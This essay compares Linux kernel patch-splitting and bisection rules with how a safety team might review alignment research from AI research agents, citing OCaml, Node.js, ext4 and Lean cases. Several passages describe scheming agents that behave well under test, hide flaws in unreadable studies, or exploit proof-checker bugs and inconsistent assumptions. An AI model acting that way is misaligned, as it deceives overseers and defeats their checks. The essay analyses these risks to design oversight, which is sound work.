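# Refusing Unreviewable Work: Can AI-Produced Alignment Research Be Required to Arrive in Checkable Pieces?

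## How Linux kernel rules make a large change reviewable

The Linux kernel is the core program of the Linux operating system. It starts the machine, divides memory and processor time among running programs, and operates the disks, network cards and other hardware. More than two thousand developers at a time work on it in public, largely by email, and many of them work for competing companies. The version released in February 2026 contained 14,344 changes by 2,141 developers, according to Jonathan Corbet's *Development statistics for 6.19* (2026), on the Linux news site LWN. The version released in August 2026 contained 16,418 changes by a record 2,652 developers, according to the engineering company BayLibre (2026). A version takes nine or ten weeks, so more than 200 changes enter the kernel on an average day.

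A developer who wants to change the kernel sends a patch, which is one proposed change with a description of what it does and why. For a larger change, the developer sends an ordered set of patches called a patch series. Maintainers, who each decide what enters one part of the kernel and answer for it afterwards, read the patches on a public mailing list, where anyone else may comment. They then accept the patches, send them back for rework or reject them. *HOWTO do Linux kernel development*, part of the kernel's documentation, describes what happens to accepted patches. They go into the maintainer's own copy of the source code (a "tree"), then into a shared copy for testing, and finally to Linus Torvalds, the kernel's creator, who keeps the main version. At that last step, maintainers usually send a pull request, which asks Torvalds to merge a whole set of changes at once, but other people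 have normally read those changes in pieces beforehand.

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on telling whether they do. It produces methods, such as new ways of training a model, and judgements about particular systems. Among the judgements developers most need is whether a system is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. This is hard to establish by watching the system, because a scheming system has a reason to behave well whenever it expects a test. A research agent is an AI system that plans and runs research tasks with little human direction. A team that uses research agents for alignment work may receive finished studies faster than its members can read them, and the agents that wrote them may be the same kind of system that the research is about.

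There are three positions on whether such a team should do what kernel maintainers do and turn away any result that does not arrive in pieces a person can check. The first is that it should refuse whatever people cannot review, however good the work may be, and leave the splitting to the author. The second is that it should accept work of any size that a machine or a measurement can check. For example, it could accept a proof that nobody has read if the proof passes a proof checker such as Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. The third is that it should distrust piecewise checking itself, because correct pieces can support a wrong conclusion. Kernel developers worked out their rules for human authors, but the Linux kernel documentation now also includes *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, which covers such things as a function written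 by a chatbot.

### The rules and the reasons for them

The rules are in several guides that come with the kernel's source code. They are written as advice, and *Posting patches*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes splitting a change as a bit of an art. But contributors have reason to follow the advice, because a maintainer who cannot make sense of a submission can leave it unmerged.

The basic rule in *Submitting patches*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, is one logical change per patch. A developer who fixes a bug in a driver (the code that operates one kind of device) and also makes the driver faster should send two patches, as should one who changes an internal interface and writes a new driver that uses it. The same edit made in dozens of files belongs in one patch, because the reviewer has only one decision to make about it. KernelNewbies, a wiki for beginners, summarizes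 the rule as splitting by function, and not necessarily by file.

Much of the reasoning concerns reviewers' attention. According to the Linux kernel documentation, if a single patch fixes a critical security bug, rearranges a few data structures and reformats the code, reviewers will quite likely pass over it and the important fix will be lost. Under a related rule, a developer who moves code from one file to another must make any changes to that code in a separate patch. A reviewer can then confirm a move of 2,000 lines by checking that the lines are identical, without working out what they do.

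Each patch must also be justifiable on its own merits. Its description has to state the problem, the effect on users and what the author did about it. An author who claims a gain in speed should give figures and mention the trade-offs. Each new version of a patch needs a full description and cannot refer reviewers to an earlier version for the explanation, partly because some of them never received it. People outside the original discussion also depend on these descriptions. Most Linux machines run kernels that a vendor or a separate stable-release team maintains, and those maintainers pick individual patches from the main version. To decide whether to copy a single fix into an older kernel, they need to know what that patch does apart from the rest of its series.

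A patch may still depend on another if the author states the dependency in the description. The rule excludes a patch whose only justification is a later benefit.

A satisfied reviewer adds a "Reviewed-by" line to the patch. *Submitting patches* defines this line to mean that the reviewer has examined the patch, has raised every concern with the author and is satisfied with the answers, and believes the patch is a worthwhile change with no known problems that would be reasons to leave it out. The reviewer does not guarantee that the patch will achieve its purpose. A less formal line, "Acked-by", may cover only the part of a patch that affects the signer's own area. If the author later changes the patch substantially, earlier approvals may no longer apply and the author should remove them. A verdict in kernel review is therefore a named person's opinion of one version of one patch, not a guarantee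 that the whole series works.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Networking subsystem (netdev)* tells contributors to post no more than about 15 patches at a time and to wait for maintainers to deal with them before sending more. The reason it gives has more to do with reviewers' schedules than their abilities. Reviewers put off a long series until they have a large block of time, but they can review a short one in a gap in the day. Several short series therefore get into the kernel sooner, and with better review, than one long one. The networking maintainers base this on experience and give no measurements. In January 2026, Simon Horman (2026) made it explicit in *docs: netdev: refine 15-patch limit* that the limit covers all outstanding patches for a given tree, not just those in one series, so a contributor can't get around it by posting three series of 15 on the same day. The limit restricts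 how fast work arrives but not how large a project can become, so a change that needs 60 patches can still get in over four rounds.

Authors seldom post their changes as they originally made them. They are supposed to divide the finished work into a new series, because reviewers want to see separate changes and, in the words of the Linux kernel documentation, "not the path you took to get to those changes". The kernel developer Al Viro, quoted in the HOWTO, compares the reviewer to a teacher marking mathematics homework, who wants the cleanest solution and not the student's failed attempts. If a developer discovers in the ninth week of a three-month project that the original design was wrong, that design should not appear in the series. Authors can explain the overall design separately, in an introductory message or an early draft.

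A reader of code loses little when the author leaves out discarded attempts, because the finished program behaves the same however the author arrived at it. The loss may be serious in research, where whether an experiment supports a claim depends partly on how many other experiments the author ran and left out. Tidying a study into a clean sequence may therefore remove evidence that a reviewer needs. A team that borrowed this rule from the kernel would also have to require a record of the discarded attempts.

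The remaining rule is that the kernel must build and run after every patch in a series. (To build a kernel is to turn its source code into a program that a machine can run.) If a maintainer applies the first six patches of ten and stops there, the result should still be a working kernel. This rule is demanding because the author must get from the old code to the new through intermediate stages that all work. It exists mainly to support a method of finding faults.

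### How bisection finds a fault

Suppose sound works on a laptop under one version of the kernel but fails under a later one, and 1,000 patches lie between them. Developers call this kind of fault a regression. They can find the patch that introduced it by bisection, without reading all 1,000. They test the midpoint of the history to learn which half contains the faulty patch, then repeat the process on that half until they find it.

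The tester first builds the kernel as it stood after patch 500 and tries the sound. If the sound works, one of patches 501 to 1,000 introduced the fault; if it fails, one of patches 1 to 500 did. A test at the midpoint of the remaining 500 patches narrows them to 250, and continuing to halve them this way finds the faulty patch in at most ten tests in all. In general, k tests are enough for up to 2^k patches (2^10 is 1,024), so doubling the number of patches adds only one test.

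Kernel developers keep their history in Git, a program that can manage the search. A sample in the Linux kernel documentation's *Bisecting a regression* shows 675 revisions left to test, in roughly ten steps. In *Fighting regressions with git bisect*, Christian Couder (2009) started a search between kernel versions 2.6.25 and 2.6.27 and had 10,928 revisions left at the first step, with about 14 steps to go. After one answer 5,480 remained, and after the next 2,740. If the tester can write the test as a script, the search can run unattended. The kernel developer Ingo Molnar had a script that built and booted one kernel after another, and marked as bad any that had not finished booting within ten minutes.

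Developers work in parallel on separate branches and merge them later, so Git needs a more general definition of the midpoint. For each suspect patch, it counts X, the patch itself plus the suspects it builds on. It scores the patch by the smaller of X and n − X, where n is the total number of suspects, and chooses the patch with the highest score. Couder works through a history of eight patches in which A, B and C form one branch, D and E form another, and the two meet at F, followed by G and H. The tester already knows that H is bad. For C, X is 3 and n − X is 5, so its score is 3. E and F each score 2 (for F, X is 6, which leaves 2), and H scores 0. Git chooses C. If C works, the tester can rule out A, B and C, which leaves five suspects. If C fails, only A, B and C remain suspects.

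Couder shows why a large project cannot practically run every test after every patch. With N configurations of the software, M patches and T tests, that would take N × M × T runs. If developers instead run the full set at only c points in the history and bisect any failures, they need about c × N × T + b × M × log₂M runs, where b is the number of faults per patch. With 10 configurations, 1,000 patches, 100 tests, three checkpoints and one fault per hundred patches (figures chosen only for illustration), testing every patch takes a million runs, while testing at checkpoints and bisecting takes about 3,100.

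One team's experience offers a little evidence of the benefit. Andreas Ericsson, a developer whom Couder quotes, reported that his team's average time from bug report to fix fell from 142.6 hours to 16.2 after the team moved to Git. The team wrote a test for each regression, bisected with it, and kept its changes small and logical. The figures come from a bug tracker that Ericsson himself thought somewhat odd, and he attributed part of the drop to his colleagues' new eagerness to fix bugs. They don't show how much the small changes contributed.

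Bisection works because a tester can run a kernel that contains only the first 500 of 1,000 patches and observe how it behaves. A reviewer cannot run the first half of a research argument. The reviewer can check whether its statements are true, but has to judge each one, whereas a person bisecting a kernel does not need to understand any of the patches until the search is over.

### What makes bisection fail

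Each step needs a clear answer, and a patch that does not build prevents one. The tester cannot check the sound on a kernel that will not start, and has to skip to another point in the history. A single skip adds little work, but untestable kernels tend to come in runs, as Couder explains, because one patch breaks the build and nobody repairs it until many patches later. Molnar and another kernel developer, H. Peter Anvin, complained that Git kept selecting one unusable kernel after another. From July 2009, Git instead jumped to a partly random point elsewhere in the history.

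That helps only if the fault lies outside the run. If it lies inside, Git stops and lists the patches that might be responsible, four in Couder's sample, but cannot narrow the list further. Somebody can still repair the history afterwards by building a side branch that combines the breakage and its fix into one patch. But this is clumsy work, and it falls to the person hunting the fault, who did not cause the breakage. The rule that every patch must leave a working kernel puts that work on the author instead.

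A wrong test result does more harm than a missing one. If the sound fails only now and then, a tester might try it once on a faulty kernel, hear music and mark the kernel as good. Git then discards the half of the history that contains the real cause. Even if every later test is accurate, the search will end at the patch just after the misjudged kernel. The Linux kernel documentation therefore recommends a few extra minutes of testing at each step when a fault appears only sometimes. It also recommends removing the suspect patch from the newest kernel after the search to see whether the fault disappears. Git cannot always remove the patch, for instance when later patches depend on it.

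Patch size also determines how much code a developer must search after bisection, which identifies the faulty patch but not where in the patch the fault lies. Suppose an author sent 13,000 lines of new code as a single patch. Ten or fifteen tests might lead to that patch, but the developer would then have to search all 13,000 lines because bisection could not narrow them further. If the author had sent the same code as 130 working patches of 100 lines each, seven or eight more tests would have reduced the search to 100 lines.

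An author can take all these precautions and still defeat bisection. In a series of ten patches, the first nine might add new infrastructure and the tenth turn it on. The kernel builds and runs after each of the first nine because nothing in it uses the new code. If patch 3 contains a mistake, every test passes until patch 10 is applied, so bisection identifies patch 10, which may consist of one correct line. The Linux kernel documentation warns against this arrangement and says that, whenever possible, a patch that adds new code should make that code active immediately. The rule allows exceptions, presumably because some structures have no use until they are complete.

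The unused infrastructure exposes a weakness in the rule that the kernel must work after each patch. A working kernel after patch 3 is evidence about patch 3 only if it runs that patch's code. Research can go wrong in the same way. An author may define a measure of deception in the first part of a study and not apply it until the last. Reviewers can easily approve the definition because nothing depends on it yet, and if the conclusion turns out to be wrong, they will look for the error in the final step.

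Merges can mislead a tester in a similar way. In an example of Couder's, one developer changes what a function does while another, on a separate branch, adds calls that rely on its old behavior. Each branch works on its own, but the merged kernel fails, and bisection ends at the merge, where nobody wrote a faulty line. People may then think that whoever did the merge combined the text incorrectly, when the problem is that the two branches expect the function to behave differently.

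### Small patches and self-contained patches

The kernel's rule on splitting patches is "entirely about logical changes that can be reviewed independently", as Corbet (2018) wrote on the kernel mailing list. He was replying to Nicholas Brown, a developer who wanted the kernel's automatic style checker to be able to warn authors whose patches exceeded a chosen number of lines. Brown thought this optional limit would prompt authors to consider what size was sensible. Logical changes vary in length, so Corbet expected a line limit to miss most of the patches that really needed splitting and to flag many that were fine.

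According to the Linux kernel documentation, a maintainer can apply a 5-line patch with barely a second glance, while a 500-line patch may take hours to review. But the rules allow a large patch, such as a significant new driver, if it contains a single logical change that is small enough in concept to describe in one line.

Splitting can also go too far. *Posting patches* describes a developer who split his changes to a single file into 500 patches and sent them all, which did not make him popular on the mailing list. The patches were not too long, but 500 messages were a poor way to show reviewers what he wanted to change in one file.

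Torvalds (2008), also writing on the mailing list, looked for a size between the extremes. Molnar had offered him some 50 patches for large x86 machines, which together touched 45 files, added 2,071 lines and removed 362. Molnar reported that the new kernel had started on both large and small machines. Torvalds did not dispute the tests, but he thought few people would want to go through 50 patches, because the three or four that mattered to each person would get lost among the rest. He expected no better feedback on a single listing of all the changes. He asked for about four groups, each covering one area and each with a combined listing of perhaps ten patches. He wanted each group to be big enough that reviewers would not quibble over trivial details, and small enough that they would not lose concentration a quarter of the way through. He suggested a couple of hundred lines per group,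 though a quarter of Molnar's total would have been about 600.

Molnar could keep the 50 patches separate, so that a later bisection could stop at any of them, while reviewers read them in groups of ten. Torvalds did not ask him to combine them into four. The best unit for finding faults may therefore differ from the best unit for reading, and a team that received research in pieces would have to decide which one it was setting.

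The two purposes can conflict. In *Bisection has other problems*, a comment on LWN, eliezert (2008) described someone who has replaced 30% of a driver with better code. According to the comment, it is extremely hard to divide such a replacement into patches that make logical sense to a reviewer and never break the driver. eliezert suggested bisecting by whole series instead of by single patches, so that the author would need fewer working intermediate stages. But the search would then end with an entire series, and somebody would have to look through all of it, as with the 13,000-line patch.

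"Self-contained" is the better name for what the rules require, provided the term has one meaning. The kernel's guides use it variously for a change that makes sense by itself, a description that does not rely on earlier versions, and a new driver that affects nothing outside its own code. In this report, a patch or claim is self-contained if someone can understand, check and justify it on its own. It may still depend on earlier pieces, as long as the author names them and a reviewer can take them as given.

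The same difference applies to research. "The model is honest" is a very short claim, but nobody can check it without first deciding what counts as honest and which questions it covers. Splitting it into shorter claims would not help if each left the same things undecided. A table of 20,000 scored answers from the model is very large, but if it comes with a written scoring procedure, a reviewer can use it to rescore 100 answers chosen at random and count the disagreements. A page limit for research agents would therefore fail in the way Corbet expected the line limit to fail, by letting the honesty claim through and sending back the table.

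## The case for refusing work that cannot be reviewed

The first position on AI-produced work is that reviewers may refuse work they cannot understand in a reasonable time, even if they have found no fault in it. The author can then divide the work, explain it better or withdraw it. This goes further than software maintainers have always gone in refusing patches that are wrong or that nobody wants.

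### Who should pay for making work reviewable

For most of the kernel's history, a large change took longer to write than to read. The effort of writing limited how much any one person could send, and an author who had spent three months on a driver usually understood it. AI coding tools remove most of that effort, but reading takes roughly as long as before. Defenders of AI-assisted work accept this too. One of them, the developer Matteo Collina, wrote in *The DCO Debate* (2026), an issue of his newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, that AI "shifts the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing it".

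If a 500-line patch takes two hours to review, 13,000 lines take one reviewer 52 hours, or 104 hours in total if the project requires two approvals. An author directing AI tools can produce that much code in a few days. This is a problem even if the code isn't bad. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* (2026) describes an analysis by the company OX Security of more than 300 code repositories, 50 of which used AI tools. The analysis found that the models' code was no worse, line for line, than people's, and that the trouble was its volume.

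Someone has to make a large change readable, and the author can do it with the least effort. An author who divides the work does it once. Otherwise, every reviewer and anyone who later looks for a fault has to work out the divisions separately. AI tools strengthen this argument because they make rewriting faster, as well as writing. A tool that produced 13,000 lines in a few days can probably also rearrange them into 40 steps that each build and run. But it could produce a neat division that no person has understood, so reviewers also need someone who can explain the parts.

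Reviewers also take on an obligation when they approve work. The rules of Node.js, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, normally require two established contributors to approve a pull request, and each approver accepts responsibility for the change. The project has to keep the code working for years, even if the author loses interest the day after the merge.

The last part of the argument compares a refusal with a hurried approval. Merging work unread makes sense only if the gain from merging it now, instead of after a rewrite, is greater than the probability of a serious fault multiplied by the loss if that fault gets in. If the probability is 5%, the gain has to exceed a twentieth of the possible loss. A careful review would lower that probability, but a hurried one barely changes it and still produces an approval, and other people who see the approval may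 stop looking for faults. A hurried approval can therefore be worse than openly admitting that nobody has read the code.

A project that refuses a contribution loses B, and may lose more if the author never returns. The loss is usually small for a new feature, but it may be large for a fix to a bug that is destroying people's files.

### The kernel's rule for tool-generated content

In January 2026, Linux kernel developers were still arguing over how much guidance to write down about tool-generated contributions. The guidelines now in the kernel documentation apply when a tool wrote a meaningful amount of the submitted work. Spelling corrections, renamed variables and reformatting are exempt. Submitters should state which tools they used, which parts the tools affected and how they tested the result. If a few short prompts produced most of the code, they should include the prompts. They must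 also understand everything they send and be able to defend it. If they can't defend it, maintainers may "reject your series without detailed review".

This allows maintainers to refuse the patches, but they may also treat them like any others, ask for extra testing, review them at a lower priority or have the submitter explain how the code works. The condition concerns the submitter's understanding, so a submitter who could explain 40,000 generated lines would meet it, but would still have to follow the separate rules about splitting.

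Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel maintainer, wanted the text to go further. He argued on the mailing list that language models differ from earlier tools because they let people with no expertise produce complete patches, and he worried about the "asymmetry between what can be submitted vs. review resource". Kernel developers frown on rejecting a patch series without a technical reason, so Stoakes regarded outright rejection of suspected "AI slop" as a new power and wanted the document to grant it openly. He also pointed out that the maintainers of the kernel's memory-management code merge patches unless somebody objects. A patch that nobody has time to read is therefore merged.

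Dave Hansen, who had posted the draft, thought the existing rules were working for now. He said he would already feel free to reject fixes from the kernel's automatic style checker in a file where its output had caused him problems too often.

Dan Carpenter, another kernel developer, objected from the opposite side. He thought it was threatening to demand that people "defend" everything, and proposed asking them to review their own patches carefully before posting, and to seek help first if they lacked the expertise. The published text kept the demand, which has the practical advantage of being easier to check. Nobody else can tell whether an author who claims to have reviewed a patch really did, but a maintainer can test whether the author can defend it by asking two or three questions, which takes far less time than reading the series.

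The compiler project LLVM adopted both demands, according to Phoronix's *LLVM Adopts "Human In The Loop" Policy For AI/Tool-Assisted Contributions*. Contributors must read and review everything a model wrote before asking anyone else to, and must be able to answer questions about it. The Debian project, which builds an operating system around the Linux kernel, voted for a milder policy in August 2026. It encourages people to disclose their use of AI. For bulk work such as large-scale patch submission, it asks for prior discussion and a person who takes responsibility for the result, according to Help Net Security.

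### An outsider's 13,000 lines for OCaml

In November 2025 Joel Reymont offered the maintainers of the programming language OCaml about 13,000 lines of code that AI tools had written. The code would let a standard debugger stop an OCaml program at a chosen line and show the values of its variables. Reymont was not a compiler developer by trade, and he said in a forum thread, *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, that he had written none of the code himself. Anthropic's Claude wrote most of it, and OpenAI's Codex reviewed it and wrote roughly the last tenth. Reymont spent several days directing the tools and stopping them from taking shortcuts. He said all the tests passed, he could follow and reason about the implementation, and people should bring any problems to him.

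The work arrived in many commits (changes recorded in Git), but they followed the path the tools had taken instead of dividing the finished feature into logical steps. Kernel authors are supposed to remove that kind of history before they post anything. A reviewer who read the commits in order would have learned how the tools had proceeded, but would still have had to work out the feature's structure alone.

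One forum member, who had a similar branch of the code, raised objections besides the size. They thought Reymont's version was largely copied from OxCaml, the trading firm Jane Street's variant of OCaml, because both lacked the same features. They also said developers were already working to bring the OxCaml version into OCaml, which would also be a large change and take time. Reymont replied that he had asked an AI to analyze where the code came from, and that it had reported substantial differences. That was a weak defense, because the question was partly about what Reymont himself knew, and he had used an AI to answer it.

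Reymont also quoted someone on the project's side, who commented that the difficulty was adding this support without creating more maintenance work than the maintainers would accept. The maintainers rejected the pull request.

When Reymont asked the forum *What is the state of DWARF support on macOS?* (DWARF is a standard format for debugging information), he already had a large pull request "almost ready to go", though nobody had agreed to the work in advance. He later explained that projects want thorough discussion and general agreement before anyone submits an implementation, which is incompatible with the most efficient way he has found to use AI. He briefly describes the goal, the tool does the work and asks him for input, and he reviews what it is doing. The commenter he quoted also called the two processes incompatible, without saying that either was wrong, and admitted that OCaml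 lacked a clear policy on AI-assisted code. Reymont decided to build his own Lisp compiler, where he would not have to bother anyone with his contributions.

His complaint has some force. If a tool can build a feature in days, a trial version may show whether the feature is feasible sooner than a month of discussion would. But the maintainers also need the discussion to decide whether they want to look after the result, and a working version cannot settle that. Reymont had offered to deal with any problems, but by the end of the thread he had moved on to other projects. He left after a cold reception, so this does not show that he would have abandoned code the maintainers had accepted, but they had no way of knowing that he wouldn't.

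### An insider's pull request to Node.js

Collina's case is harder for a policy of refusal, because he could answer for his work. He sits on the Technical Steering Committee of Node.js. Over Christmas 2025 he used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to build a virtual file system, which lets a program use files that exist only in memory. In his newsletter he said he had chosen the architecture, checked every line and understood what every part did and why. He thought authors should be able to respond to feedback without asking the AI again and to maintain the code a year later, and that saying "I reviewed it" was not enough.

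In mid-March 2026 the work came to almost 19,000 lines. On March 23 the description of the pull request, *Virtual File System for Node.js* (2026), listed 11,202 changed lines of tests, 9,234 of code and 1,281 of documentation. Collina said the work was so large because it had to intercept existing Node.js functions at more than 164 points. He had not split it because his priority was to validate the design of that integration, which he found extremely hard to separate from its actual use.

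Fedor Indutny, a long-standing contributor, started the petition *No AI code in Node.js Core*, which asked the steering committee to vote against AI-assisted development and to refuse rewrites of the core by language models. InfoQ's *NodeJS Proposes Built-In Virtual File System, Sparking Debate Over AI-Generated Contributions* reported that Indutny doubted whether anyone could certify the right to submit such code, and whether reviewers could adequately verify so much of it. The first doubt is legal and would apply equally to a ten-line change. Sebastian Springer, a JavaScript engineer, argued in *Should AI implement core features in critical software?* that a ban would be unenforceable because maintainers cannot reliably tell where code came from. He wanted projects to define who is responsible for a contribution instead.

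Reviewers found problems that Collina's own check had missed. On the day the pull request opened, the Node.js developer Joyee Cheung remarked that the design seemed to overlook feedback the project had gathered from users four years before. In March another reader questioned the numbers that the new code gave to open virtual files. They started at 10,000, and Linux may give the same numbers to real files. Collina moved them to a range above one billion. Reviews ordinarily find problems like these, but they did so here even though Collina was an expert who said he had read everything.

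On May 6 Collina moved part of the work into a separate pull request after all. Its first patch, Collina's *vfs* (2026), adds the virtual file system without connecting it to Node.js's ordinary file functions or to the way Node.js loads programs. The patch was still long, with nearly 5,000 lines in just eight of its files. But developers could already use the new file system directly, so it wasn't the kind of unused infrastructure that misleads a bisection. According to divybot (2026), the project merged this pull request on May 23, behind a switch that is off by default, while the larger one stayed open. Divybot is an automated account that was adding the same feature to Deno, a rival of Node.js. The connection to the ordinary file functions also arrived in May, according to a monthly changelog, *Node 26 ships QUIC, VFS, DTLS, and major hardening* (2026).

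The design of the integration changed as well. In the large pull request, a developer could place a virtual file system at an ordinary path such as /virtual, or lay it over a real directory to replace chosen files. In version 26.14.0, as described in Node.js' *Virtual File System*, every virtual file system goes into a reserved location where no real file can exist, so a virtual file can never hide a real one. Collina was right that the integration most needed checking, but he was too pessimistic about separating it from the rest. The large pull request may still have been useful, because it gave reviewers a complete working version to discuss for three months.

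In May, the steering committee had yet to vote on AI-assisted contributions, according to InfoQ. That month the project merged the extracted patch, which lists Claude as an assistant. *Trip report* (Wu and Cheung, 2026) describes an April meeting in London where contributors discussed requiring short design documents and explicit agreement from maintainers before anyone sends a large pull request. Reymont would presumably object to that requirement too.

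### A late pull request for ext4

Ted Ts'o is the longtime maintainer of ext4, a part of the kernel that organizes files on disk. On November 24, 2026, he sent Torvalds a pull request that added 41,197 lines and removed 621. It contained 94 commits by 35 authors, and about 38,000 of the changed lines were in 22 test files, leaving around 3,500 elsewhere, according to Linux Stans (2026). Ts'o described most of the bug fixes as AI-generated. The fixes included one for a data-loss bug and others for memory errors triggered by corrupted file systems. He said the tests would make it safer to validate AI-generated patches.

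The kernel accepts new features for about two weeks after each release, during the merge window, and then spends six to ten weeks on fixes. Ts'o sent his request well into the fix period. Torvalds replied four hours later that tests and an update of this size belonged on a separate branch until the next merge window. He rejected the idea that anything labeled a fix can go in late, because a bug that has stayed hidden for a long time is subtle, so its repair touches something subtle and may itself be wrong. He merged the request anyway and said he would ignore the next one like it.

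Ts'o apologized. He had put the tests at the end so that Torvalds could easily drop them, and he offered to send a new request without them. Torvalds answered that he had already done the merge and did not think it worth undoing. The tests had conflicted with other changes, and his fixes for the conflicts looked obviously correct to him, but he had not run the tests.

His complaint was mainly about timing, and he still accepted the package. Linux Magazine's *Linux 7.4 is "Much Healthier" Thanks to AI* reports that earlier in the same release cycle he had said he was much happier to see AI-triggered work in the merge window than in the weeks after it. Root.cz's Czech account, *Ted Ts'o to od Linuse schytal*, adds that nobody could properly check so large a package.

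Ts'o could make his offer only because the work came in ordered pieces, which would have let Torvalds take the fixes without the tests. But Torvalds had already merged the work by then. Refusing work is easy before a merge but difficult afterwards, and a reviewer who objects only then can do little more than issue a warning.

The largest of the three submissions was accepted within half a day, and the smallest was the only one that maintainers turned down. The submitters' standing fits these outcomes better than the size of their submissions. Reymont was a newcomer to the compiler, Collina a committee member and Ts'o a maintainer with decades of experience. The cases differ in too many other ways to prove that standing decided the outcomes. But considering standing would be sensible, because a reviewer who cannot read everything has to rely partly on what is known about the author.

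### A safety team in the maintainers' position

Those disputes were about code, so applying them to alignment research is an argument by analogy. Suppose a safety team receives ten studies a week from research agents and has time to read only two properly. Under a rule like the kernel's, the team would send back any study that no member could explain and defend, without having to show that the study was wrong.

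Some of the argument for refusal is stronger for AI-produced alignment research than for kernel patches. A research agent can rewrite a study as often as the team asks, and refusing its work is less likely to drive it away. A hurried approval is also more dangerous. A faulty kernel patch may stop the sound working on somebody's laptop, and the owner will complain. If a study wrongly concludes that a model is not scheming, there may be no visible sign of the error until the model does serious harm. A scheming agent could also hide a flaw in a study too long for anyone to read, and a team that refused all such studies, good or bad, would remove that opportunity.

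The rule does not, however, guarantee the team a person to question. Kernel maintainers can question the human who submits a tool's work, but a research agent may deliver its study directly. The team could question the agent, but a capable model can give fluent answers about a bad study as easily as about a good one. If the study is about the same kind of system as the agent, the agent's answers are not independent evidence either. The team would therefore have to appoint a member to answer for each study, and could hold that member to Collina's standard of replying without consulting the AI.

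Requiring submitters to understand the work would save a safety team less time than it saves open-source maintainers. Kernel maintainers who require this shift the effort to someone outside their group, but a safety team would shift it to a colleague. If a study takes 20 hours to understand and five members each have ten spare hours a week, the team can understand two and a half studies a week under any rule. The team gains only if the agent splits the work in a way that makes each study quicker to understand, or if one person's thorough reading replaces several shallow ones.

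The team could save more time by requiring an agent to submit a short plan before it runs a study, a practice Reymont disliked. In a few minutes, a member can read two pages on what the agent will measure and what result would count against its hypothesis. Reymont objected that discussion slows down an author who works alone with AI. The objection is weaker here because the team runs the agents and would otherwise spend its own hours on studies of the wrong question. The agent may not follow even a good plan, so someone still has to check the finished work.

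Trust based on an author's record is also harder to extend to an AI agent. Torvalds had known Ts'o's work for many years. An agent may also have a long record of good results, but if it is scheming, it has a reason to do well on tasks people can check and save its dishonesty for one they can't.

The harm from refusing a study depends on what the company would do without it. If the company will not release a model until a study supports its safety, refusing an unreadable but reassuring study only delays the release. If the company releases models unless someone shows a danger, refusing an unreadable study that reports one may remove the only warning. This second policy resembles the memory-management custom that worried Stoakes, under which silence counts as consent. A team could therefore apply the rule strictly to reassuring results and treat an alarming result as a reason to investigate,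 even if nobody can yet vouch for the study.

A team that accepts only what its members can defend will also turn away correct and useful results that none of them can follow. Better research agents will produce more such results, so the team will lose more useful work under this rule as agents improve.

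## The case for accepting large work that a machine or a measurement can check

The second position on AI-produced work is that size matters only when people have to read everything. Kernel reviewers already work this way on a small scale when they approve a move of 2,000 lines by confirming that the lines are identical. On this view, a team should accept work of any length, even if none of its members can follow it, as long as it comes with a test that the team trusts and can run itself. The author's standing and ability to answer questions then matter much less.

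### What a proof checker does and what people still have to read

The best case for this position comes from mathematics. The proof checker Lean, which dates from 2013 according to Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), turns a proof written in its own formal language into a very long list of small, explicit steps. A small part of the program, called the kernel, then checks each step. It accepts a step only if the step follows, by one of a fixed set of logical rules, from an axiom (a starting assumption that nobody proves), a definition or something it has already accepted. Because the kernel applies the same rules to every step, a longer proof takes more computer time but no more human attention.

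The checker is software and can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, which led to a short spike of bug reports for Lean and other checkers. Some people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a difficult proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent try this unless someone told it to. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, explains that the usual protection is to run the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Breitner also created con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

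A checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but not that this statement matches the one its author described in English. The mathematics blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A two-line version in Lean looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

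That mistake is harmless in one respect, since nobody can prove a false statement. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, and the checker will correctly accept the proof. Jason Rute (2025) wrote in the Lean community's online chat that inconsistent assumptions are a simple way for an AI-written proof to look believable when it isn't. He also warned that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

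People therefore still have to read the statement, the definitions it uses and the assumptions behind it. These are usually much shorter than the proof, but they can be long. Stating the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, in Lean takes more than 10,000 lines of code. The AI company Axiom produced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite groups. According to Xena, the statement depends on around 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions were right was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem.

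That is reasonable evidence for a complete list. If the definition of one group were wrong, the list would probably leave out a real group, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. The same reasoning fails for a claim such as "this model never deceives its users". A definition of deception that is too narrow makes the claim easier to prove, so a successful proof is no evidence that the definition is good.

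Readers also need to know which claim the checker was given. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that the checker had verified the main result.

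### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis says that its other zeros are all complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He published it only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files.

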